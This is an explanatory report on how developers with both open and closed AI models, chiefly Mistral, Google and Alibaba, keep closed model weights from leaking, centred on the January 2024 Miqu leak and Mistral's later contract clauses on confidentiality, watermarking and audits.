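# How developers with both open and closed AI models keep the closed ones separate

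## How closed models reach partners and early customers

Several companies, including Mistral, Google and Alibaba (which develops Qwen), publish some of their AI models for anyone to download and keep others closed. They still provide the closed models to paying customers, cloud companies that resell them, and early-access customers, which receive a model before its general release. How much control the developer keeps depends mostly on who has a copy of the model's weights, the files that store its learned parameters.

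### Weights, and why publishing them is final

Those files contain the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Running a language model means doing a very long series of multiplications and additions with these numbers. The software that does the arithmetic is often free to download, but the weights are expensive to produce. According to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, Mistral trained its current flagship, Mistral Large 4, for about two months on 4,000 Nvidia processors. The model has a trillion parameters (for practical purposes, a trillion weights). Anyone with a usable copy of the weights can run the model without asking the developer, and can train it further, for instance so that it stops refusing dangerous requests.

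That makes weights worth stealing. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote the main public study of the problem, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), for the research organisation RAND. Irregular, a security company that one of the co-authors runs, has a summary with the same title. The summary puts the number of distinct ways to steal weights at 38, with possible thieves ranging from opportunistic criminals to the intelligence services of large states.

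An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, though licences vary. Google moved its Gemma models to Apache 2.0, a standard licence that permits commercial use and modification, only with Gemma 4 in April 2026. The Next Web (2026) described the new terms as more permissive than the old ones. A closed model is one whose weights the developer does not publish, however many customers hold copies under contract. A mixed developer offers both kinds.

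Publishing a model's weights is final because every download is a complete copy with no connection to the developer. Google announced in *Gemma 4* that developers had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants of them. All of these would keep working if Google took the originals down. A hosted service, by contrast, can be stopped by its owner. Mistral no longer answers requests to its early models Mistral 7B and Mixtral, but their weights remain available, according to Chan (2026) in *Every Mistral AI Model Explained and Compared (Nov, 2026)*, a guide that a recruitment firm's co-founder compiled from Mistral's documentation. A leak is just as final as a release, because one copy on a public file-sharing site is enough for others to download the model, though they would have no licence to use it.

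### Who keeps what closed in December 2026

Mistral's general-purpose models, Large 4, Small 4 and the small Ministral 3 family, are all currently open-weight and all listed in its *Models Overview*. The models it keeps closed are specialized. Chan names Codestral, which completes programmers' code, the document reader OCR 4.1 and the Voxtral 3 speech models. Alibaba decides which models to keep closed by size. On 16 November it launched its 2.4-trillion-parameter flagship, Qwen4-Max, without publishing the weights (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). On 4 December it released a far smaller model of the same generation under Apache 2.0 (TechNode, 2026, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*). Google has the most stable arrangement of the three, with two separately named families. It publishes Gemma and keeps Gemini closed.

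### Five routes to a customer

A developer can deliver a closed model in at least five ways. The first two rows of the table below cover hosted access, where the model runs on the developer's or a cloud company's servers and the customer never holds the weights. With customer-held weights, the customer stores the weights in readable form on its own machines under contract.

| Route | Who could copy the weights | What the developer can see | Can it cut off access? |
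|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own servers | Its own staff, or an intruder | Every request, unless it has agreed not to keep them | Yes, at once |
| Cloud company's servers | The same, plus some of the cloud company's staff | What the cloud company passes on | Yes, with the cloud company's help |
| Sealed hardware at the customer's site | Nobody at the customer, if the seal holds | Little, and nothing if the machine is offline | Partly, by withholding updates or renewals |
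| Customer-held weights | Anyone at the customer who can read the files | What the customer reports | Only on paper |
| Copy on a phone or in a browser | A skilled and determined owner of the device | What the app sends back | By an update, but not for copies already extracted |

Most customers use the model on the developer's servers. They send text to an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another, and get text back. Early access now often works the same way. Alibaba opened a limited preview of Qwen4-Max on 11 November, five days before the launch. Mistral offered Large 4 as a hosted preview from 6 October and held back the weights for another three weeks, so the companies trying it had no copy of the weights to leak.

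The ability to stop the service is useful to the developer but makes customers uneasy, since they have no say in when it happens. Mistral has announced that it will stop serving Large 3 and Medium 3.5 on 30 April 2027, six months after it marked them as outdated. It also uses this unease to sell its open models. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) describes its pitch to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI.

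When a cloud company hosts a closed model, little changes for the customer, but the weights are now in another company's data centre. Mistral's *Deployment* page lists Microsoft's Azure, Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud, Snowflake, IBM and Outscale as places to use its models, and Google is also a competitor. Even developers with a strict policy have let another company hold their weights. In an October 2023 post quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI wrote that it shared the weights of its unreleased models only with its partner Microsoft and gave everyone else access through the API. A developer can negotiate security terms and check on them more easily with one large partner than with six.

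Some customers cannot send their data out, either because the law forbids it or because they don't trust the network, so the model has to run where the data is. Google sells this as Google Distributed Cloud. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes two versions, both of which offer Gemini. The air-gapped version has no outside connection and runs on hardware that Google supplies. The connected version runs on the customer's own hardware while Google manages the software. Protecting the weights then depends on the machine itself, particularly on confidential computing, which keeps data and weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor. The developer cannot remotely shut off an air-gapped model, but it can refuse to supply the next update or build in an expiry date beforehand.

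Customers who hold the weights have them as ordinary, unsealed files. A system administrator, contractor or engineer with the right permissions can copy them as quickly as any other large file, and the developer can't see it happen. The developer can demand deletion or sue, but it can't verify that every copy is gone. In January 2024, an employee of an early-access customer leaked Miqu, a Mistral model. Mistral's documentation now offers local deployment for open-weight models, and lists cloud companies and its own computing service, Mistral Compute, for commercial ones. Mistral may also offer other arrangements under private contracts.

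The last route is to put the model on devices that the public owns. Google has shipped Gemini Nano, a small closed model, inside Android phones and the Chrome browser. Encryption and the phone's own security make the weights laborious to extract, but a great many people have these phones, and only one of them has to succeed. The loss would be limited, because a model has to be small to fit on such a device. A developer that chooses this route has in effect decided that losing the weights would be acceptable.

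### Why a mixed developer may be different

A developer with only closed models can forbid staff to send weights outside the company. A developer that also releases open models can't, because sending weights out is part of the work. The same engineers may use the same scripts to package one model for public download and another for a single customer. The serving systems overlap as well. Mistral runs its open and closed models behind one API, and the software that Google installs on customers' premises includes a gateway that directs each request to whichever model suits it, Gemini or an open one. Shared tools save money and are probably better maintained than two separate sets would be, but a single wrong setting could make a private upload public. This inference is based on how the work is organised, not on a count of leaks.

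The two lines share designs too. Google says that it built Gemma 4 from the same research and technology as Gemini 3, and Qwen4-35B-A3B uses Alibaba's latest architecture. Competitors can therefore learn something about the large model from the published small one. In a later report, RAND judges that "algorithmic insights" (roughly, the know-how behind a model) are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across so many people and documents. A competitor who knows the design still lacks the weights and would have to pay for the training, but knowing the design makes a stolen copy more useful. Free programs such as vLLM and llama.cpp already run Qwen4-35B-A3B. To the extent that Qwen4-Max has the same architecture, much of the work of getting a stolen copy to run is already done, and the thief's main problem would be finding enough hardware for 2.4 trillion parameters.

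People who follow open-weight developers are used to models appearing with little warning, and they spend a lot of time guessing at the next one. In June 2026 a nonexistent Mistral model called "Le Chaton Fat" went viral on X and Reddit, with benchmark charts and, in some versions, a claimed size of more than 30 trillion parameters. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined in the joke, and in October the company nicknamed its real trillion-parameter model "Le Chonk", as Franzen recounts. That joke was harmless, but when an unexplained file appears under a mixed developer's name, outsiders can't quickly tell whether it is a hoax, a deliberate teaser or a theft, and downloads continue while they argue. If a file were said to be the weights of a wholly closed developer's flagship, people would assume from the start that it was stolen or fake.

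A model line can also change status from one version to the next. Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed after publishing earlier flagships. Mistral has moved in the same direction with its speech models. An older Mistral catalogue, which lists Large 3 but not Large 4, shows the previous realtime transcription model under Apache 2.0 and the previous text-to-speech model under a non-commercial licence. The Voxtral 3 versions of both, in preview since 20 October, are available only through the API, though Mistral may yet publish them. In the meantime, a partner who was free to pass on the old version must not pass on the new one, which has nearly the same name. Contracts can make this clear, but the people who handle the files usually don't read the contracts.

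However, a leak does less harm to a mixed developer that plans to publish the model soon. Large 4 is the clearest case. Mistral said on 6 October that it would publish the weights on the 27th, and it did so on the 29th (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). A leak in mid-October would have ended Mistral's exclusivity about two weeks early. The thief would also have had a worse model than the published one, since Mistral kept training during the preview. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, Mistral reports 41% for the published version and 28% for the preview.

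Even then, a leak would do some harm. Mistral used those weeks to have developers, cybersecurity specialists and government authorities test the model, and a leak would have put it into general circulation before they had finished. The model's refusal rate on harmful cyber requests rose from 95% to about 97% over the same period, so a leaked copy would have refused slightly fewer of an attacker's requests. Mistral could also have lost money. Under Large 4's licence, companies that sell it as a hosted service are supposed to obtain a separate licence, and a leak would have let less scrupulous hosts start early without one.

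A leak does less harm only when the model is already on its way to publication. That is not the case for Qwen4-Max or Codestral, which Alibaba and Mistral sell as services, or for Gemini, the flagship that Google keeps closed while publishing Gemma. Developers with both open and closed models tend to close the ones they have chosen to earn money from, and a leak of one of those hurts them about as much as it would hurt any other developer.

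## The Miqu leak of January 2024

In January 2024, nine months after its founding, Mistral lost control of a closed model it had given to an early-access customer. The spread of the files is easy to trace because much of it happened in public on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. It is less clear how the files got out, because almost everything known about that comes from one post by Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch.

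### From upload to confirmation

On about 28 January a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. VentureBeat reported that a link to it appeared the same day on 4chan, an anonymous message board, possibly posted by the same person. The model's original description was only 491 bytes long. Its one useful detail was that the model used Mistral's prompt format, the pattern of markers that a chat model expects around a user's message.

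That was a weak clue, since anyone can train a model to use another company's format. The name was a stronger clue. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JP Morgan, wondered on LinkedIn whether "miqu" stood for "MIstral QUantized". The "70b" meant 70 billion weights, and Mistral had never published a model of that size.

Some users suspected that Mistral had leaked the model on purpose. The company had released a model in a similar way before. According to Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, it posted a torrent link to its Mixtral model on 8 December 2023 and did not publish an explanation until three days later. Other users guessed that an employee or a customer had leaked the model without permission.

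Mensch confirmed the leak on X on 31 January, writing that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked)" copy of an old model. To start working quickly with a few selected customers, Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, as soon as it had access to its whole computing cluster. Pretraining, the long first stage of training, finished on the day Mistral released Mistral 7B. The investment firm a16z dates that release to September 2023, so the model was about four months old when it leaked.

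"Retrained from Llama 2" most naturally means that Mistral took Meta's weights and continued training them, which takes much less computation than training a model from scratch. The leaked files fit that reading, since they have 80 layers, like Llama 2, and load in the standard software for Llama models.

Mensch also visited the Hugging Face page. He proposed an edit to the model's description, titled "Might consider attribution", but didn't ask miqudev to take the model down. miqudev accepted the edit, which is still in the repository's history. On 4 February, four days after Mensch announced that he knew where the leak came from, the account's owner approved a joke video that another user had submitted (modster, in *Add miku.mp4 to the readme*), so they were apparently not in hiding.

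### What quantisation did to the files

Quantisation means storing each weight with fewer bits, which makes the file smaller but lowers the model's quality somewhat. Developers usually distribute weights at 16 bits (two bytes) each, so 70 billion weights take 140 GB. At exactly five bits each, they would take about 44 GB.

Miqu Dev uploaded three versions, labeled 2-bit, 4-bit and 5-bit. All three are larger than their labels suggest, because the file format also stores scaling factors and keeps some of the more sensitive layers at higher precision.

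| Version | File size | Actual bits per weight | Share of the 16-bit size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-bit | 48.8 GB | about 5.6 | 35% |
| 4-bit | 41.4 GB | about 4.7 | 30% |
| 2-bit | 25.5 GB | about 2.9 | 18% |

The reduction to 4 bits let more people run the leaked model, because the smaller file fits in the memory of two high-end gaming graphics cards, whereas a 140 GB model needs several data-centre processors. By 1 February Second State, a software company, had the model running in its office on a Jetson, a small Nvidia computer. If the leaker had posted only 16-bit weights, the leak would have reached far fewer people in the first few days, although others would soon have made smaller versions.

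### How good it looked

Most of the early excitement came from Miqu's score on EQ-Bench, a test in which a model reads a dialogue and predicts how strongly the characters feel particular emotions. Paech (2023) built the test from 60 questions and reported in *EQ-Bench* that models' scores correlated at 0.97 with their scores on MMLU, a much broader multiple-choice exam. On 30 January an X user called N8 Programs announced that the 4-bit Miqu file had scored 83.5, behind only OpenAI's GPT-4 and ahead of Mistral Medium, Mistral's best commercial model at the time. TechBriefly reprinted the post, and much of the press coverage compared Miqu with GPT-4.

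The score seems sound. A later Hugging Face thread, *Is the difference really significant?*, gives Miqu 82.91. It cites the benchmark paper's finding that repeat runs of the same model vary by 2.93% on average, which is more than two points at this level. A small lead over Mistral Medium would therefore mean little. Sixty questions about feelings in dialogues are also weak evidence of how a model compares with GPT-4 in general.

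Other tests showed more modest results. A user quoted by Second State placed Miqu just behind Mistral Medium on MT-bench, which grades conversations, and at about 61% on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. A rebuilt copy scored 74% to 75.5% on MMLU, depending on the setup, and 68% to 70% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, according to figures on Hugging Face. TechBriefly described a test based on German data-protection exams, in which Miqu got 17 of 18 questions right but ignored an instruction to answer "OK". Mixtral, which anyone could already download legally, got them all right and followed the instruction.

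The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that in the first community tests, Miqu matched or beat Mixtral in most cases and beat Mistral Medium in some. That is probably about right. Miqu was one of the strongest models people could run on their own machines in early 2024, and it performed nearly as well as a product Mistral was selling.

### The rebuilt copy and its descendants

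Miqu's files were suitable for running the model but not for modifying it, since the usual training and merging tools expected 16-bit weights. Volunteers solved this within two days. On 30 January, a user called 152334H published a copy converted from five bits back to 16, according to Featherless' *miqu-1-70b-sf*, a page on a commercial hosting service. It was the second attempt, and 152334H noted that its weights were arranged "less wrongly" than in an earlier conversion.

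Labonne called the new copy "unquantized", but the conversion could not undo the quantisation. Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a small number of values, and the conversion only stores the rounded values in a longer format. The new copy is about three times the size of the 5-bit file but holds no more information. Its answers matched the 5-bit model's "roughly (but not entirely)", in 152334H's words, which was good enough for further training.

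Developers began releasing fine-tunes of Miqu (versions trained further on new examples) almost at once. Featherless' *MiquMaid-v1-70B* (2024) dates the MiquMaid fine-tune to 31 January, the day of Mensch's post. Another fine-tune, Senku, scored 84.89 on EQ-Bench, according to Hugging Face's *Senku 70B Full GGUF*, but its lead over Miqu is well within the noise.

Others merged Miqu with itself or with other models, which combines the layers or weights of existing models without new training. The recipe in Hugging Face's *miqu 1 103b GGUF* stacks three overlapping 40-layer blocks from Miqu's 80 layers into a 120-layer model. Hugging Face's *miquliz 120b GGUF* alternates slices of Miqu with slices of an unrelated model. The most popular merge seems to have been Midnight-Miqu, which Featherless' *Midnight-Miqu-70B-v1.0* (2024) dates to 29 February and describes as an uncensored model for role-play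 and storytelling.

Hugging Face lists 25 fine-tunes, 50 merges, 13 adapters (small add-on files that alter a model's behaviour) and 14 re-quantised versions made from the rebuilt copy alone. These counts include only models on that site whose makers declared where they came from. 152334H, who had no evident right to the weights, published the rebuilt copy under a home-made licence that allowed almost everything except merging, but people merged it at least 50 times anyway.

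### The removal request

After Mensch's post, a user filed a formal complaint with Hugging Face, arguing that the site should take the model down unless the uploader explained its origin within a set time. The user cited respect for Mistral's contributions and the risk of a precedent that would discourage other companies from publishing models. Replies in Hugging Face's *Ethical issue(s)* thread were mostly hostile. One user promised to upload the files again if they disappeared, and another was already sharing them by torrent. A third urged staff to contact Mistral before acting, because "mistral seems to not care".

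Nobody from Hugging Face replied in the thread. On 7 February, BarraHome posted a second complaint, *Ethical issue(s)*, against the rebuilt copy. BarraHome wrote that the model had been stolen from Mistral, then closed the complaint the same day.

The original repository still listed all three files in April 2025, more than a year after the leak, and its discussion pages were still up that November. In June 2026, Hugging Face was still offering MiquMaid, a model derived from Miqu, with instructions for running it.

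Hugging Face's inaction is easier to understand because the complaints came from bystanders, while Mistral, which owned the model, had publicly suggested an edit to the page instead of asking for the model's removal. Mistral may have raised the matter privately, but if it did, the files stayed up. The day after Mensch's post, The Decoder reported no sign that Mistral planned to have the model removed. The case therefore doesn't show how quickly the site would act on a serious demand from a developer.

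### Was it Mistral Medium?

Many people concluded that the leaked model was Mistral Medium itself. TechBriefly used the phrase "Mistral Medium leak" in a heading, and Second State titled its instructions "How to run the legendary Mistral Medium". Second State also reported that many readers took Mensch's post as a subtle confirmation. In the post, he called the leaked model old and said that Mistral had made good progress since, but he didn't mention Medium.

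Several facts support a close relationship between Miqu and Mistral Medium. The two models scored similarly, and users found their answers alike. *Mistral Medium 1.0* (Mistral AI, 2023) gives Medium a context of 32,000 tokens (word fragments), and Miqu's is about the same, roughly eight times what Llama 2 accepted when Meta released it. This similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because Mixtral has a context of that length too. The dates also fit. Mistral offered Medium from 11 December 2023 and described it as a prototype, and a model that finished pretraining in September could easily have been an earlier stage of it.

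This evidence can't distinguish an early version of Medium from a separate model that the same team trained on similar data. It supports about as much as the description on Senku's page, "allegedly an early mistral medium". Miqu was likely a predecessor of Medium. The files are less likely to have been identical to the model Mistral was selling in January 2024, since Mensch called the leaked model old and Medium was then the company's best product.

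While Medium was available, an outsider could have tested this more directly by sending both models the same prompts and comparing the probabilities they gave to each next word. Mistral retired Medium 1.0 on 16 June 2025, so only people who hold its weights can now run that test. Mistral's documentation invites customers to contact the company for the weights. At least one user, Nexesenex, asked Mistral to settle the matter by publishing the weights of "Mistral Medium (Miqu?)" and got no reply on the page (*Miqu / Mistral Medium f16 / bf16 weights*).

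### What Mistral has not disclosed

Mistral doesn't appear to have named the customer, published any part of the contract, or said whether the employee or the employer faced a penalty. Mensch's post was friendly and Miqu Dev's account was active afterwards, which suggests that Mistral did not respond aggressively in public. There could still have been a private settlement, a lost contract or a dismissal. The simplest explanation is that the employee ran the account, but this isn't certain.

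The role of the watermark is unclear too. A weight watermark is a hidden pattern in a copy of a model that can show where the copy came from. Suitable techniques existed at the time. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes one that rearranges a model's weights so that each client's copy contains different numbers but behaves identically. If Mistral used something like this, it could have identified the customer directly from the leaked files.

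Mensch knew within three days which customer was responsible, and he mentioned the watermark in the same sentence. Both facts are consistent with a watermark specific to each customer, but there are other possible explanations. Mistral had given the model to "a few selected customers", so it may have found the source by calling them, or the customer may have come forward. The watermark may also have been the same in every copy, which would prove that the model was Mistral's without showing whose copy had leaked. Announcing that a leaked file carries a watermark also warns other customers, whatever the watermark can reveal.

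It is also unclear who made the small files. People normally make several quantised versions from one full-precision original, so whoever made these three probably had the 16-bit weights. If the leaker made them, he or she held back the best version. If Mistral made them, the customer may have received only the reduced files, perhaps because it wanted to run the model on modest hardware. Quantisation would then have limited Mistral's loss, since nobody outside the company could rebuild the original.

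### Which control failed

Mensch blamed one of the customer's employees for copying files that he or she had no right to publish, and the word "over-enthusiastic" suggests that the employee was more a fan than a thief. This explanation gives developers little to work with, because those that hand out readable weights didn't hire the people who can open the files and usually don't know their names. *TRAP* (2024), a paper from the following month on recognising which model is behind a service, noted from an earlier leak of Meta's Llama weights that one person's questionable behaviour is enough to break a controlled distribution.

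The decision to hand over the weights therefore mattered more, because with hosted access the same enthusiastic employee could have leaked only some of the model's answers or a password. Mistral had commercial reasons to share the weights. In McKinsey's *Creating a European AI unicorn*, Mensch presented customisation as one of the company's selling points, since Mistral licensed the weights and a customer's technical team could modify them "at will". The customer may also have had data that it couldn't send out. Mensch said Mistral had distributed the old model "quite openly", which doesn't suggest strict conditions.

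Haste probably played a part in that decision. Mistral had no public API when pretraining finished in September 2023, and the one it opened in December had a waiting list. A company that wanted to try the model in the autumn would have needed either the model's files or private hosting, and a start-up a few months old would have struggled to build secure hosting for each early customer. This explanation depends on when the customer got its copy, which is not public. If that was after December, Mistral gave out the weights even though it had a hosted alternative.

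The model's age may also have mattered. By January Mistral had moved on to better models, but customers still had copies of the old one. People tend to guard an outdated file less carefully than a current one, and an employee might more easily persuade himself that publishing it would hurt nobody. It is unknown whether Mistral had asked for old copies back.

### Whether the leak did harm

Mistral had good reasons to take the leak lightly. It was too late to remove the model, and trying would have annoyed the developers whose goodwill had made Mistral known. The publicity was also mostly flattering, because outsiders were impressed by a model that Mistral considered out of date. Mensch ended his post by telling them to "stay tuned". People who built on Miqu even promoted the company. The credits for the 103-billion-weight merge include thanks to Mistral for the "original (unreleased) model"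 and a recommendation of its newer official ones.

Mistral also launched a better model, Mistral Large, on 26 February, four weeks after the leak, and made it available only through the API (Willison, 2024, *Mistral Large*). Mensch later told the investor Elad Gil, in *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*, that offering it on Microsoft's Azure had brought in about 1,000 customers almost at once. A year later he was still pointing to the company's growth while denying that it planned to go public (Goldman, 2025, *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source*).

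This growth does not prove that the leak was harmless. Demand for AI models was rising everywhere in 2024, and Mistral might have grown slightly faster if a free near-equivalent of Medium had not been available. Comparing Medium's sales before and after the leak would be the obvious way to check, but nobody has published those figures.

A better argument that Mistral's losses were small is based on who used the model. Miqu came without a valid licence, and the people who built on it knew this. One of them, wolfram, warned users that a merge was "based on a leaked asset" and that they ran it at their own risk. According to Featherless' *Midnight Miqu 70B v1.5 Safetensorsfix*, the makers of that version declared it suitable for personal use only. Mistral wanted customers such as banks and hospitals, which would be unlikely to build a product on such a model. Most of the hobbyists who ran Midnight-Miqu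 to write stories would not have paid for an API. Some small hosting companies offered Miqu's descendants commercially, so Mistral probably lost a little revenue there.

The leak also did harm that is harder to value in money. Mensch had to reveal that Mistral had built a customer model on Meta's weights, which was awkward for a company that promoted itself as training its own models. The people who tuned and merged Miqu also removed some of its restraints. This probably added little danger, because uncensored versions of other open-weight models already existed and Miqu was only somewhat better than the best of them. The danger would be greater if a leaked model were far ahead of anything public.

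The complaint on Hugging Face also predicted that leaks would make companies more reluctant to share models. Mistral's behaviour offers little support for this. Medium had been closed before the leak, and Large followed the same commercial plan. Mistral kept publishing other models and letting customers hold copies of closed ones. Willison (2025), in *Medium is the new large*, noted that customers could host the closed Medium 3 on their own machines. The Decoder has reported that Mensch still argues that companies should keep AI in their own hands. There is no public evidence that the leak made other early-access customers trust Mistral less.

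The loss also shrank quickly. In January 2025 Mistral released a 24-billion-parameter model under the Apache 2.0 licence. Willison (2025), in *Mistral Small 3*, quoted the company's claim that it was on par with Llama 3.3 70B, a much newer model of Miqu's size. By then almost anyone choosing a model for its abilities had a better, legal alternative. Some users stayed attached to Miqu's writing style for longer. In October 2025 Midnight-Miqu 1.5 was in a public Hugging Face collection kept by the user synergy-float, listed with 8,940 downloads.

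## Mistral's controls since the leak

Mistral kept giving customers copies of closed models after the Miqu leak. It relies mainly on contracts to protect those copies, and two sets of its terms are public. It handled its largest model differently in October 2026, letting customers and partners use it for three weeks before the weights were available for download.

### Medium 3, a closed model that customers could host

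Mistral launched Medium 3 in May 2025, fifteen months after the leak. It didn't publish the weights, but customers could run the model on their own machines with at least four GPUs. Willison found this option more interesting than the model's low price. The Decoder reported that companies could also train the model further and connect it to their own systems.

Sacra, an investment research firm, describes customers running Mistral's models on four or more of Nvidia's A100 or H100 cards, which have up to 80 GB of memory each. If Medium 3 ran on four of these cards, its weights would take up less than 320 GB, and a complete copy would fit on a cheap portable drive.

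Sacra adds that these customers download Docker images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. A Docker image makes installation easier but doesn't protect the weights. Encrypting them would give only limited protection, because ordinary hardware has to decrypt the weights in memory to run the model, and an administrator can read them there. Customers who train a model further usually need readable weights anyway.

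A Medium 3 customer was therefore in much the same position as the company whose employee leaked Miqu, and Mistral evidently thought the business was worth the risk.

### Medium 3.5 and its licence

Mistral published the weights of the next major version, Medium 3.5, on 28 April 2026, the date given in Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5* (2026). The model has 128 billion parameters. Once the weights were public there was nothing left to leak, but Mistral kept some control over who may use them through what it calls a Modified MIT License. (The standard MIT licence allows almost any use.)

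This licence allows commercial and non-commercial use, "with exceptions for companies with large revenue", according to the model's description on Hugging Face, Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B*. AI Productivity's *Mistral Medium 3.5 Launches with Open Weights but No Commercial Use* wrongly says that even a freelancer's automation would break the rules.

The description doesn't define large revenue. The most likely threshold is the one in Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), a licence of the same name for Devstral 2, an earlier coding model. Under that licence, a company loses all rights if its worldwide revenue exceeded $20 million in the preceding month. The limit also covers modified versions, including other people's. Companies above the limit can ask Mistral for a paid licence or use the model on Mistral's servers. VentureBeat concluded that larger companies could not use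 Devstral 2 even internally, and the licence's wording supports that.

The same sentence includes the revenue of the user's employer, so read literally, it would bar someone who works for a large bank from running the model at home as a hobby. Mistral seems unlikely to enforce that.

Twenty million dollars a month is $240 million a year, and many of the banks and manufacturers that want AI on their own premises earn far more. If Medium 3.5 has the same limit, these companies can download the model but still have to buy a licence. Mistral no longer controls who has the files, but it can still charge the companies most able to pay, which also tend to have lawyers who read licences. This works as a way of earning money, but it would not stop criminals, or hobbyists like those who built on Miqu, from using the model.

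### The contract for customers who buy through a partner

Mistral still expects some customers to hold weights that it hasn't published. Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026) define "Specific Access" as any product where the customer has access to the weights. The terms took effect on 28 May and apply to customers who get Mistral's models through a cloud company or a reseller. The models may run in the cloud company's data centre or on the customer's own machines.

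A customer with Specific Access must protect the weights at least as strictly as its own confidential information of similar sensitivity, so the protection required depends on the customer's own practices. A defence contractor would presumably keep the files on a restricted network, while a marketing agency might keep them on an ordinary shared drive, and both could claim to comply. A separate section on confidentiality requires at least reasonable care. It also limits access to confidential information to directors, employees and consultants who need it and are bound by a written agreement at least as strict as Mistral's own terms.

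If anyone obtains the weights without permission, the customer must notify Mistral immediately by email and give the time, nature and impact of the incident, the model affected, and the measures the customer has taken or proposes to take.

Customers also acknowledge that Mistral uses security measures "such as watermarking" to make its models traceable. Under the terms, these measures apply to "each Model" supplied under Specific Access, which could mean one mark per model or one per customer. The next sentence refers to "that specific copy", so a separate mark for each customer seems more likely. Mistral adds that the mark does not give it access to the copy or the customer's data. Whether such a mark survives changes to the weights is a technical question that can't be answered from the contract.

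Mistral's terms cap its own liability at what the customer paid for the product in the previous twelve months, but they set no such cap for the customer. They also specifically rule out any limit on either side's liability for breaking the licence or the confidentiality rules. A company whose employee published the weights could in principle owe Mistral far more than it ever paid for them. Mistral would have to prove its losses, though, and the Miqu case suggests that this would be difficult.

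When the contract ends, the customer has seven days to destroy every copy on its machines, including versions it has customised, and certify that it has done so. A company could therefore lose months of its own work. The contract also ends automatically if Mistral's agreement with the cloud company or reseller does, which the customer can't control. Nolan quotes Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, saying that customers in regulated industries ask above all for "business continuity". Holding closed weights gives them less of it than they might assume, because they can lose the right to run the model even though Mistral can't switch it off.

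The destruction rule applies only when the contract ends. A customer that switched to a newer model under the same contract could therefore keep an outdated copy like Miqu without breaking this rule.

Mistral can also audit customers who run the models on their own machines and bought them through a reseller, but not those who got the same files through a cloud company. It must give thirty business days' notice, may audit only once a year, and must send an outside company with no competing interests. It keeps this right for a year after the contract ends. The auditors check whether the customer has kept to its licence and destroyed its copies. Mistral could argue that they may check security as well, because the licence is conditional on following the terms as a whole, but the clause doesn't mention the Specific Access rules.

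### The contract for direct customers

Companies that buy directly from Mistral and run its products themselves agree to a different document, *Additional Terms for Use of Mistral AI Products on Customer Infrastructure* (Mistral AI, 2026), which took effect on 25 March. It supplements a main agreement, which may cover subjects that these terms leave out.

Its audit clause is stronger because Mistral needs to give only ten business days' notice, may send its own staff, and may check compliance with the whole agreement. The limit of one audit a year, the right to audit for a year after the contract ends, and the consequences are the same. If auditors find unauthorised use, Mistral can charge the unpaid fees or order the customer to destroy unauthorised copies, and a customer found in breach pays for the audit.

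The duty to report incidents is also wider for direct customers, because it explicitly covers suspected as well as confirmed access to the weights. The partner contract comes close to this in its general confidentiality section, which includes incidents that may lead to a disclosure. After an incident, a direct customer must take any steps Mistral reasonably requests to limit the damage, and pay for them. The partner contract requires cooperation but doesn't specify who pays. A direct customer's duty to report continues indefinitely after the contract ends.

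Direct customers whose subscriptions have a usage limit must also send Mistral a count of their seats, pages or nodes every quarter. The published sentence still has square brackets around it, possibly left over from a template. These reports help Mistral bill correctly, but they wouldn't reveal that somebody had copied a file.

The supplement does not cover watermarks, certified destruction or who may see the weights. The main agreement may well do so, since it would be odd for Mistral to ask less of the customers it deals with directly. Mistral only recommends how to configure the machines and leaves the customer solely responsible for its own set-up.

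The dates don't support reading these controls as responses to the Miqu leak. The contracts took effect more than two years after it, but an effective date only shows when a version came into force, and Mistral may have used the same wording long before. The watermark is the only measure that can be dated, and it came before the leak, since in January 2024 Mensch described the leaked copy as watermarked. Clauses on confidentiality, audits and destruction are also common in software contracts, so Mistral might have had all of them in 2023.

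### Miqu under the current clauses

The table below shows how the clauses would apply to a leak like Miqu, in which a customer's employee copies the weights and posts them anonymously. "Partner" and "direct" refer to the two contracts.

| Clause | Contract | Main use | Likely effect in the Miqu case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only staff who need the weights may see them, under written agreement | Partner | Prevention | Could have kept the files from the employee, unless the job required them |
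| Protection as strict as for the customer's own secrets | Partner | Prevention | Depends on how well the customer guarded its own files |
| Certified destruction within seven days | Partner | Prevention | Would have removed the old model only if the contract had ended |
| Immediate notice of incidents | Both | Detection | Little, because the customer probably didn't know before the public did |
| Yearly audit | Direct, and partner for reseller customers | Detection | Could find extra copies on company machines, but not one on a home computer |
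| Quarterly usage reports | Direct | Billing | None |
| Watermark | Partner | Blame | Could have shown whose copy it was, if each customer's mark differed |
| Steps to limit damage, at the customer's expense | Direct | Blame | Would have come after thousands of people could download the files |
| No limit on liability for breaking confidentiality | Partner | Blame | Could have let Mistral claim its losses from the employer |

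Only the clauses in the first three rows could have stopped the leak, and they all depend on the customer. Mistral states in the partner contract that it has no access to the infrastructure where its models run, so it can't check who opens the files or detect a large transfer out of it. These customers are paying partly for Mistral's promise not to look.

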